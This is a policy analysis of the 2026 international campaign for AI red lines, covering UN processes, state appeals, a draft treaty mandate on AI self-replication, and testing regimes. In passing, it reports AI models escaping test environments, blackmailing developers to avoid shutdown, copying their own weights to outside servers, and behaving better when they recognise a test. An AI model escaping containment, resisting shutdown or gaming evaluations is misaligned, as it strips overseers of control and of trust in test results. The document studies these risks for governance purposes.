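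Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes, and human oversight came up under another. Tanner and colleagues describe the session at length but record no agreement on red lines. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and access to AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for the campaign because it needs governments' support, and many of them worry more about missing out on AI than about restraining it.

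The scientific panel has 40 members and two chairs, Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the Global Call. In its first report, presented in Geneva, the panel found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. But the chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

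This was probably wise, since critics could easily have accused a panel led by two signatories of campaigning. It also meant that the panel would not choose red lines for governments. The organisers wanted a brief on which red lines are technically verifiable. The panel could still publish one, but the briefs it had planned in July were on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. Another brief, released the day before a UN summit in November, was on capacity-building.

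### September 2026

On 7 September that year, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also called for international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" he asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He said that AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off is too powerful.

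The first example had already happened by July, when OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

Türk addressed the governments that host AI companies and those in the supply chain. He also wanted independent verification and planned to write to the companies directly, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). These governments are far fewer than the UN's members and have more influence over the technology. This approach is difficult because the most important of them is the United States.

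Two weeks later, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September Finland and Norway published a joint appeal on frontier models, the most advanced AI models, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed it, according to the Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later the signatories included 21 countries and the European Commission, and by 24 September more than 27 heads of state and government had signed.

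According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Both measures would help enforce red lines, but neither is itself a red line. Still, this was the first time a group of governments had asked for part of what the campaign wanted, and they did so voluntarily, outside any UN negotiation.

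On 22 September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and called for common standards for testing models (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Guterres warned the same day against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). The week ended without a resolution on red lines or a date for negotiating them.

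### A limit on self-improvement

On 24 September AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety, published its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with CeSIA and The Future Society. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which is then better at building the next one. The signatories want governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely".

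In July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders had already warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Türk had also asked for a limit by then. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the leaders' appeal, Brakel (2026) backed Türk's request and urged governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

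The Global Call already included self-improvement among its examples, but the September statement's new demand is stricter. The Global Call's example would prohibit AI systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a company whose managers approved every step would comply, however fast its models improved. Under the September statement, the company would also have to show that the process was safe.

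The organisers also changed how they wanted governments to set red lines. Companies already set, measure and judge their own limits on self-improvement, so the statement proposes that governments use these limits to establish a common threshold and have an independent party verify it. Developers would have to show an authority with enforcement powers that their models are safe, including models they only use internally. Auditors would choose their own tests and could publish the results. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and governments would prepare an international response, including ways to shut systems down.

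This programme is more practical than a list of a dozen prohibitions because it concentrates on one danger that the developers themselves acknowledge and gives governments institutions to build. It leaves most of the Global Call's subjects for later, including mass surveillance and AI that impersonates people. The statement mentions the end-of-2026 deadline but sets no new one. It calls for more governments to join the Finnish-Norwegian coalition and for all governments to open negotiations on thresholds "now". By 28 September, when the statement was only four days old, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it, far fewer than had signed the Global Call.

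### Paris, Bridgetown and one more year

On 9 November, governments and companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) presents these risks as a shared responsibility that no state, company or international organisation can manage alone. French President Emmanuel Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. A company could keep both pledges and still release a dangerous model.

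Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the close, he asked states only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, as quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His appeal for an autonomous weapons treaty had also been unclear about whether states should start or finish the work.

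The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres also wanted support for countries that could not do all this themselves. He included no prohibitions, so governments could adopt all of it without agreeing on any red lines.

Guterres's deadline is weaker than the one he set in 2023 because he leaves office at the end of December 2026, when the year he gave governments will have barely begun, and in late November the UN had yet to choose his successor. The summit's outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urges more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that participants also called for support for an international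 initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and that Finland's minister saw this as a response to the September appeal.

The day after the summit, Guterres repeated his request to the Security Council. He called for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and for treaty talks on autonomous weapons, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports no deadline for either.

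### The United States and China

The scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement on how companies develop AI would have little effect without the United States and would be very hard to sustain without China.

The US government opposes the kind of enforcement the organisers want. Trump's June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. In September, American technology executives agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety at a meeting with the president. At the Global Dialogue, an adviser from the White House science office spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

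The organisers have looked for common ground with the administration, pointing out that its AI Action Plan calls for an "evaluation ecosystem" on which governments could base thresholds. But Transformer notes that the administration also complains in the plan that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. The organisers also count Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, though this is hard to reconcile with his government's actions.

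China is more willing to talk about global rules, and would like to host the institution that makes them. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. China released an action plan for cooperation at the same time, and security is one of its eight areas. At home, China already prohibits AI services from producing some kinds of political content, and its safety framework recommends avoiding or strictly controlling high-risk uses. None of this commits China to the Global Call's red lines or its deadline, and the Chinese government does not appear to have endorsed either.

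The two governments' promises to each other on military AI are narrow, and neither has offered to let outsiders verify compliance. But these promises are closer to a red line between the two leading AI powers than anything the UN produced in 2026.

### Objections and replies

When the call appeared, Transformer objected that the signatories had not specified the red lines, and expected American opposition to prevent much concrete action. The organisers reply that governments should draw the lines, with scientific advice. They also report that participants in six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

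Agreement on subjects is a modest start. Diplomats in the CCW agreed for years that the human role in autonomous weapons mattered, but disagreed about what the law should require. The post on the OECD's site suggests making the lines precise by having experts first identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area.

Its example of a hard case is a ban on AI that seeks power. A system might seek more computing power just to finish a user's harmless task. The post tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Installing a useful program might meet this definition, so regulators would have to decide what "substantially" means before they could test anything.

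Self-replication is easier to define than recursive self-improvement, because copying a program is an identifiable act. The use of AI in AI development ranges from an engineer using it to write part of a training program, which is routine, to a system that designs, trains and tests its successor by itself, with many arrangements in between. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Negotiators would need an answer before they could set the threshold that the September statement calls for.

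The post concludes that the developers of today's large language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Nobody fully understands how these models reach their outputs. The models learn by imitating people, who do many things that the red lines would forbid, and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards.

Its answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. The operator of a nuclear power station must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. This position is consistent but much more drastic than the campaign's public case that red lines prevent disasters while "allowing safe innovation to continue". If regulators applied it strictly to behaviours, they might have to keep most current models off the market. Supporters such as Gabriel Wang, in CIVICUS's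 *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, present the limits as a way to prevent catastrophic misuse. They would need to explain which models could pass.

The organisers answer the objection that such an agreement is impossible with a list of earlier treaties, several from the Cold War. The list is better evidence that rivals can agree than that they can do so quickly and with strong enforcement. In the press release, the organisers cited biological weapons and human cloning, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and the UN's declaration on cloning is not binding. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with its international inspectors, is much closer to what they want for AI, but states took more than a decade to negotiate it.

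Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the director of CeSIA, made a better argument at the launch, quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). If nations cannot yet agree on what to do with AI, he said, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do". Governments have less to agree on in a short list of prohibitions than in a complete system of regulation, but the campaign also demands enforcement, which requires a large part of that system.

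### The position in December 2026

No international agreement on AI red lines exists as the deadline arrives. There is no draft, and no negotiating body has a mandate to write one. The organisers' more modest goals for the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, also appear out of reach. An AFP report in The Express Tribune described international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream".

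Narrower or weaker commitments do exist. European Union law prohibits certain uses of AI, including social scoring, and the Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI and human rights. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal and the Paris pledges are political promises.

The autonomous weapons campaign was much further along when Guterres proposed its 2026 target in 2023.

| | Autonomous weapons, late 2023 | AI red lines, December 2026 |
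|---|---|---|
| Forum | The GGE, which had met since 2017 and was about to receive a three-year mandate | The Global Dialogue, due to meet once more, in May 2027, with no mandate to negotiate |
| Text | Eleven agreed principles, the GGE's 2023 report and a draft protocol from eleven states | Campaigners' examples and general appeals by leaders |
| Supporting states | 164 votes for a General Assembly resolution on the risks; 70 states behind a joint statement in 2022 | More than 20 countries behind an appeal for control of frontier models |
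| Time left | About three years | Less than a month for the Global Call; about a year for Guterres's framework |

Even with these advantages, the autonomous weapons campaign had not secured a treaty, or even a mandate to negotiate one, by the end of 2026. An agreement on AI red lines would also have to cover a wider range of dangers.

The AI campaign has one advantage of its own. Altman and Amodei, whose companies would have to obey the rules, have proposed on-site inspectors to test their systems, according to Brakel. He welcomed the offer but warned governments not to give the companies protection from liability in return. Inspectors could begin to develop the methods that a treaty would need, although a company could end inspections it had agreed to voluntarily.

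The gap in state support may be smaller than it appears in the table. The 164 governments that voted on autonomous weapons in 2023 asked only for urgent attention to the risks, while the leaders who signed the September appeal wanted mandatory testing. No government appears to have put AI red lines to a vote in the General Assembly, so nobody knows how many states would support them.

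## Intermediate outcomes open to an AI red-lines campaign

The Global Call's deadline will pass without an agreement, but its supporters could still win something smaller in the next two years. The table applies the five questions about partial outcomes to six candidates, and none does well on all five.

| Outcome | Commits the states that have the technology? | Settles content? | Fixes the next step? | Can anyone check compliance? | Lasts when governments change? |
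|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of one or two red lines | No | Yes | No | It gives testers something to test | Probably, because others can reuse the text |
| General Assembly resolution | Politically, if they vote for it | Partly | It can | No | The text lasts, but support may not |
| Negotiating mandate | Only to talks, if they attend | Only the subject | Yes | No | Usually, until its end date |
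| Pledge among states with frontier developers | Yes | Yes, on one point | No | Hardly | Poorly |
| Common testing and reporting | Only if their companies take part | Methods and thresholds | Through regular updates | Yes | Better where national law requires it |
| Treaty among willing states | Probably not | Yes | Yes | If the treaty provides for it | Yes, unless members withdraw |

### Red lines in existing rules

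The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a list of binding red lines. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and include subliminal manipulation, public social scoring, the exploitation of vulnerable people and some live facial recognition. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, and foreign companies that sell in the EU must also comply.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes red lines as non-negotiable, but the Act's bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing child, and the Act does not cover military or national security uses. Its bans also apply to what people do with AI, so a developer whose model copied itself would not break any of them, though the developer might breach the Act's separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

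American state laws on frontier developers mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

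The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a real red line. It barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban and followed California's approach.

The promises companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul sound more like red lines than any of the state laws do. Twenty technology organisations agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached one.

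These pledges have not been very durable. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics faulted it for this in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that continue, so its promise to stop is least reliable when stopping would set it back the most.

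California's law gives such promises some legal force, because a developer has to follow the framework it has published. But the developer can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. An international threshold would close this gap, since no company could change it alone.

### A definition of one or two red lines

The UN's scientific panel or national AI safety institutes could draft a definition, and governments could endorse it at the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Experts have already done some preparation. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session in which 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of safety institutes and frontier companies, identified AI risks that they thought nobody should ever permit. They also discussed whether limits would be enforceable and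 politically feasible.

Self-replication is probably the best behaviour to start with. The post on the OECD's site describes it as an AI system "copying or improving itself without human approval". Since self-improvement is much harder to define, negotiators would do better to cover copying alone. They might draw the line at an AI system starting a working copy of itself on any computer without specific authorisation from the people responsible for the system.

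A company that runs thousands of copies of its chatbot, and adds more when demand rises, would not cross this line, because its engineers have authorised the copies. A model that sends its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to a rented server would cross it, even if the server's owner accepted payment. The authorisation therefore has to come from the people responsible for the model, not from the owner of the computer.

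Other cases are harder. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to use whatever computing resources it needs, and the agent starts a second copy of itself to finish sooner. The word "specific" would make this a violation. Companies would object that they give software such general permissions every day, and drafters might have to allow copies that stay inside the company's own network and shut down when the task ends.

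A ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse would attract the widest support as a second red line. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced an AI Child Safety Pledge at the July Dialogue. But such images are already illegal in many countries, so this red line would add less to existing law than one on self-replication.

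Agreeing on a definition could take years and would not commit anyone to a red line. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took nine years to characterise autonomous weapons because armies had an interest in almost every word. Few people openly defend self-replicating AI, so a definition of it should be easier to agree on. Legislators and courts could then use the text even if the governments that endorsed it left office.

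### A General Assembly resolution with a recorded vote

A resolution could name one or two red lines, declare that nobody should cross them and invite states to negotiate. The Global Call's organisers have suggested such a resolution, and a majority of member states could adopt it over American or Chinese objections.

The campaign would benefit from a recorded vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe AI, in March 2024, without one, which gave little indication of which governments would accept a prohibition. The annual votes on autonomous weapons, by contrast, made the American change of position in 2025 public and gave campaigners a list of governments to persuade.

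Sponsors would have to offer something to the many governments that care more about access to AI than about restraining it, such as help with skills and computing power, or money for poorer countries to take part in the talks. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) proposes a trust fund for this purpose, similar to the one that supports the UN's climate panel. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote the article with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora.

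A campaign could borrow wording from the UN's human rights office, which in 2021 recommended a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with international human rights law, and moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems. Hickok and colleagues call its report a foundational resource for groups that want red lines. But a resolution on self-replication would add something new, whereas the recommended ban mostly repeats existing law, a weakness it shares with much of the GGE's text.

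The Assembly's next regular round of resolutions is in autumn 2027, but it can also act between rounds, as it did in August 2025 when it created the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. A poor result is a greater risk than delay. If only sixty states voted in favour, opponents could cite the number for years, so sponsors would need to count their support privately before asking for a vote.

### A negotiating mandate

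No existing UN body on AI can negotiate a red line. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as an informal forum that meets for two days a year, with no new money from the UN's regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij still want the Dialogue to produce a "roadmap" with annexes that governments can negotiate, but states would first have to authorize someone to negotiate them. The General Assembly could set up a separate working group for this.

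In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted by only 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a cybercrime treaty that Russia wanted. The United States and the EU's members voted against, but took part in the talks, and the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote five years later. They joined the talks because they expected a treaty with or without them and preferred to influence it. They might decide differently on AI, where a treaty without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

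A mandate for a single red line could be short:

1. The General Assembly establishes a working group, open to all member states, to negotiate a legally binding treaty on AI systems that copy themselves.
2. The treaty shall prohibit the development, release and operation of AI systems that start a working copy of themselves without specific authorisation from the people responsible for them. The group may refine this definition, but may not make the prohibition voluntary.
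3. The group shall meet for thirty days in three sessions, and shall submit a treaty text to the Assembly within twelve months of its first meeting.
4. The group shall seek consensus. If it fails, a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting shall decide.
5. The treaty shall set out its tests and numerical thresholds in an annex. A technical committee shall review the annex every six months, and its changes shall take effect after ninety days unless a third of the parties object.
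6. Until the treaty enters into force, the Assembly calls on states to make developers test for this behaviour and report any case within 72 hours.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the clearest account of the terms that the CCW adopted in November 2026. These terms differ from the model on every main point.

| Clause | Model mandate | November 2026 mandate |
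|---|---|---|
| Form | A binding treaty | An instrument of undecided nature; the GGE will recommend whether to make it a protocol |
| Content | A prohibition of one behaviour | How humanitarian law applies, how to implement it, and whether to codify or develop it |
| End date | Twelve months after the first meeting | A report to the annual meeting in 2028 |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Consensus, for both the instrument and the report |
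| Meeting days | 30 in one year | 10 in 2027 and 10 in 2028 |

The clause on form would be the hardest to obtain. The GGE's old and new mandates both leave the form open, so opponents of a treaty can take part without conceding anything. The clause would require them to accept the principle of a treaty at the start, so fewer would take part.

The model has the advantage of covering only one subject. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers is also limited to one narrow category, and states adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in war. By May 2026 it had 111 parties, according to 日本時事新聞. Negotiators on AI would have to avoid adding surveillance, election manipulation and everything else on the Global Call's list, since each addition would bring new opponents and more terms to define.

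The decision rule is the model's main advantage over the CCW and also its main drawback. A two-thirds vote would have kept the word "negotiate" in Geneva. But the United States could still refuse to sign, and sponsors may be tempted to reassure everyone by providing that the treaty takes effect only once the leading AI states have joined. Those states would then have a veto at ratification instead of in the negotiations. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has a similar provision, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it has still not entered into force.

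Meeting days are cheap. The CCW's estimate for ten days of talks is $348,700, so thirty days at the same rate would cost a little over $1 million. When governments limit the number of days, the reason is usually unwillingness rather than cost, although small delegations do struggle to staff long sessions.

### A pledge among the states with frontier developers

An agreement between the United States and China, perhaps with Britain and France, would commit the countries that matter most. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that rivals can cooperate from self-interest alone, and that seeing a common threat may be enough to bring them together. He also supports the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal for a light "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", with shared definitions,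 minimum safeguards and ways to respond collectively.

The presidents' statements on nuclear weapons and military operations concern decisions that governments make. A pledge on frontier models would have to restrain private companies, and an American president could not do that just by promising it to Xi Jinping. The US government could write a condition into its contracts with developers, but it would need a law to bind companies without such contracts, and the administration has rejected mandatory licensing.

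The two governments could more easily promise to warn each other. If an American or Chinese model copied itself onto foreign computers, the government that learned of it first would notify the other and help shut down the copies. This would build on the channel for AI incidents that they agreed to set up in September. The promise would cover the response to a crossed red line rather than set a red line, but both governments would have to decide what counts as self-replication. Neither would have to admit inspectors.

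Like other political promises, such a pledge could lapse under a new president. It would be most likely to last if officials began exchanging warnings regularly and found them useful.

### Common testing, incident reporting and verification

Testing has the most support of the six outcomes. Finlay wants new AI systems independently tested against agreed thresholds before release, safety protocols published, and incidents reported after release. Türk and the leaders behind the Finnish-Norwegian appeal have made similar requests. Camelli and de Mooij propose a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" with common test methods, shared risk categories and minimum disclosure rules for developers.

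Regulators could start without a treaty. New York and California, for example, could agree on one form for incident reports even though their deadlines differ, and later open it to regulators abroad. Finlay recommends building a common baseline from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments and the G7's code of conduct, and testing joint regulation in a few countries first. Financial regulators already run cross-border trials of new products this way.

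A test for self-replication is feasible. Evaluators can put a model in an isolated network, give it a task and a rented server, and see whether it obtains its weights, copies them and starts the copy. The UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the necessary skills, in 2025. These tests measure what a model can do when asked, but not whether it would replicate without authorisation, which is what the red line concerns. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than afterwards.

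A testing requirement is also not a red line unless failing the test blocks release. Read literally, Finlay's demand that developers release systems only after independent tests would let them release a system that failed. Even blocking the release of failed systems would come too late for a model that copies itself inside the laboratory before anyone considers releasing it. The September statement on self-improvement dealt with this by covering models that companies use internally.

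The risk for a campaign is that governments might set up testing and consider the subject closed. But testing would give an early start to verification, which takes years to develop and which every binding agreement would need. Inspectors who had spent two years testing models could also tell negotiators which prohibitions were enforceable.

### A treaty among willing states

The countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian appeal could begin with rules for their own authorities, such as a ban on social scoring. They would also have some influence over foreign developers, because a government can decide which products may enter its market, as the EU does with its AI Act. If willing states together required proof that a model does not copy itself, a developer in California would have to supply the proof or give up its customers in those states.

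Developers might give up a small market, but they would find it much harder to leave the EU, so a treaty of this kind probably depends on the EU taking part. Market rules also cover only products on sale, not a model that a company keeps for its own research.

Red lines could be added to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can join. The convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on AI uses that are incompatible with human rights, but a party may conclude that it doesn't. The post on the OECD's site overstates this by describing the convention as containing a moratorium on such uses. A protocol to the convention could ban them, at least for the states that accepted it.

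Willing states could finish quickly if one of them acted as host, as Canada and Norway did for their treaties. As of early December, no government appears to have offered.

### Thresholds and the speed of AI

An AI treaty could be out of date before it is finished. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI "time horizons" double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly software work.

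If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in two years, growing about a hundredfold. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, the slow end of the range that the UN's scientific panel gave.

| Period | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, between reviews of the model annex | 1.7 | 3 times | 2 times |
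| Twelve months, the model mandate | 3.3 | 10 times | 3 times |
| Fourteen months, the landmine talks | 3.9 | 15 times | 4 times |
| Two years, the November 2026 mandate | 6.7 | 100 times | 11 times |
| About three years, to the end of 2029 | 10.3 | 1,200 times | 39 times |

METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will hold that long, but negotiators can't safely assume it will stop. A model's danger does not grow in proportion to its time horizon.

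Suppose negotiators began in January 2027 and decided to apply strict rules to models with a time horizon of 270 hours, ten times the current level. On the faster trend, public models would reach that level after twelve months, at the end of talks under the model mandate or halfway through a two-year mandate. Ratification would take longer still, so every leading model might be over the threshold before the treaty bound anyone.

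A prohibition of a behaviour stays applicable for longer. "No AI system may copy itself without authorisation" means the same for a model with a time horizon of one hour as for one of a thousand hours. The test for it goes out of date, though, because a more capable model may find ways of copying itself that the evaluators did not anticipate. Tests and numbers are therefore better placed in an annex that a committee can change every six months. At the faster rate, models would improve about threefold between reviews, which is uncomfortable but perhaps manageable.

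Governments have accepted fast treaty revision before. Under the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all parties without a new ratification. States agreed to this partly because they trusted the scientific advice and could see which industries the rule would affect. An AI committee with similar powers would have to earn that trust, and the United States would be especially reluctant to give it.

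Speed is also an argument against treaties. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States told the CCW that a non-binding text on autonomous weapons would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification (日本時事新聞). This is generally correct, but the same paper proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version by the end of 2029. On METR's trend, AI would improve more than a thousandfold by then.

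### Whether to accept a weak outcome

Campaigners disagree about what to do when governments offer less than they asked for. Stop Killer Robots told states to reject any mandate for less than a protocol. When states adopted a weaker mandate anyway, Max Tegmark, quoted by Løvold, complained of an "empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Verity Coyle, now at Human Rights Watch, called the outcome "disappointing" because the technology was "racing ahead", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

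Supporters of accepting a weak outcome reply that it can be improved later. Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, told the same news agency that the new process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. The mandate neither requires nor prevents this. The earlier talks offer some support for the argument, because a non-binding set of elements became the text from which more than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate.

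Stop Killer Robots welcomed those 70 states, so it did not oppose all partial outcomes. Once a text such as the elements exists, it requires nothing more from its supporters, whereas a mandate keeps diplomats busy until its end date and gives governments a reason not to start talks elsewhere. A campaign on AI red lines could therefore accept almost any definition or set of tests, but it should be much more careful about a long mandate with a consensus rule.

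Research on international law offers reasons both for and against seeking soft agreements. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) argues that governments reach soft agreements more easily, give up less freedom under them, and can learn from them before accepting firmer duties. This argument fits AI well because governments are unsure what the technology will do and what they would lose by accepting rules. But Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) finds that when powerful states want different things, governments may use soft law to weaken or compete with binding rules, as in the dispute between the United States and Europe over genetically modified food.

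George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often obey treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. A binding ban on something no government wants may therefore achieve less than a voluntary rule that changes how companies test their models.

Some non-binding measures have later become treaties, and others have not. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding in 1967. A voluntary 1989 scheme, under which exporters of hazardous chemicals sought the importing country's consent, became a treaty in 1998. But in 2005 states that had spent years discussing a convention against human cloning settled for a declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.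 No treaty on human cloning has followed.

These examples cannot show how often soft law becomes binding, since people remember the successes, but they suggest that prior agreement among governments matters. The United States and the Soviet Union had both said before the 1963 vote that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space, so the resolution recorded an existing agreement. Governments disagreed about whether to allow cloning for medical research, and the cloning declaration did not resolve that disagreement.

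Self-replication looks more like the case of weapons in orbit. No government or company has an obvious reason to want a model that spreads beyond its control, so a non-binding commitment against self-replication might well become law. Mass surveillance is closer to the case of cloning, because many governments already practise some form of mass surveillance and would insist on wording that lets them continue. Recursive self-improvement is harder to place, because many developers have warned about it while their companies compete to achieve it. A voluntary limit would last only as long as each company believed the others were keeping it.
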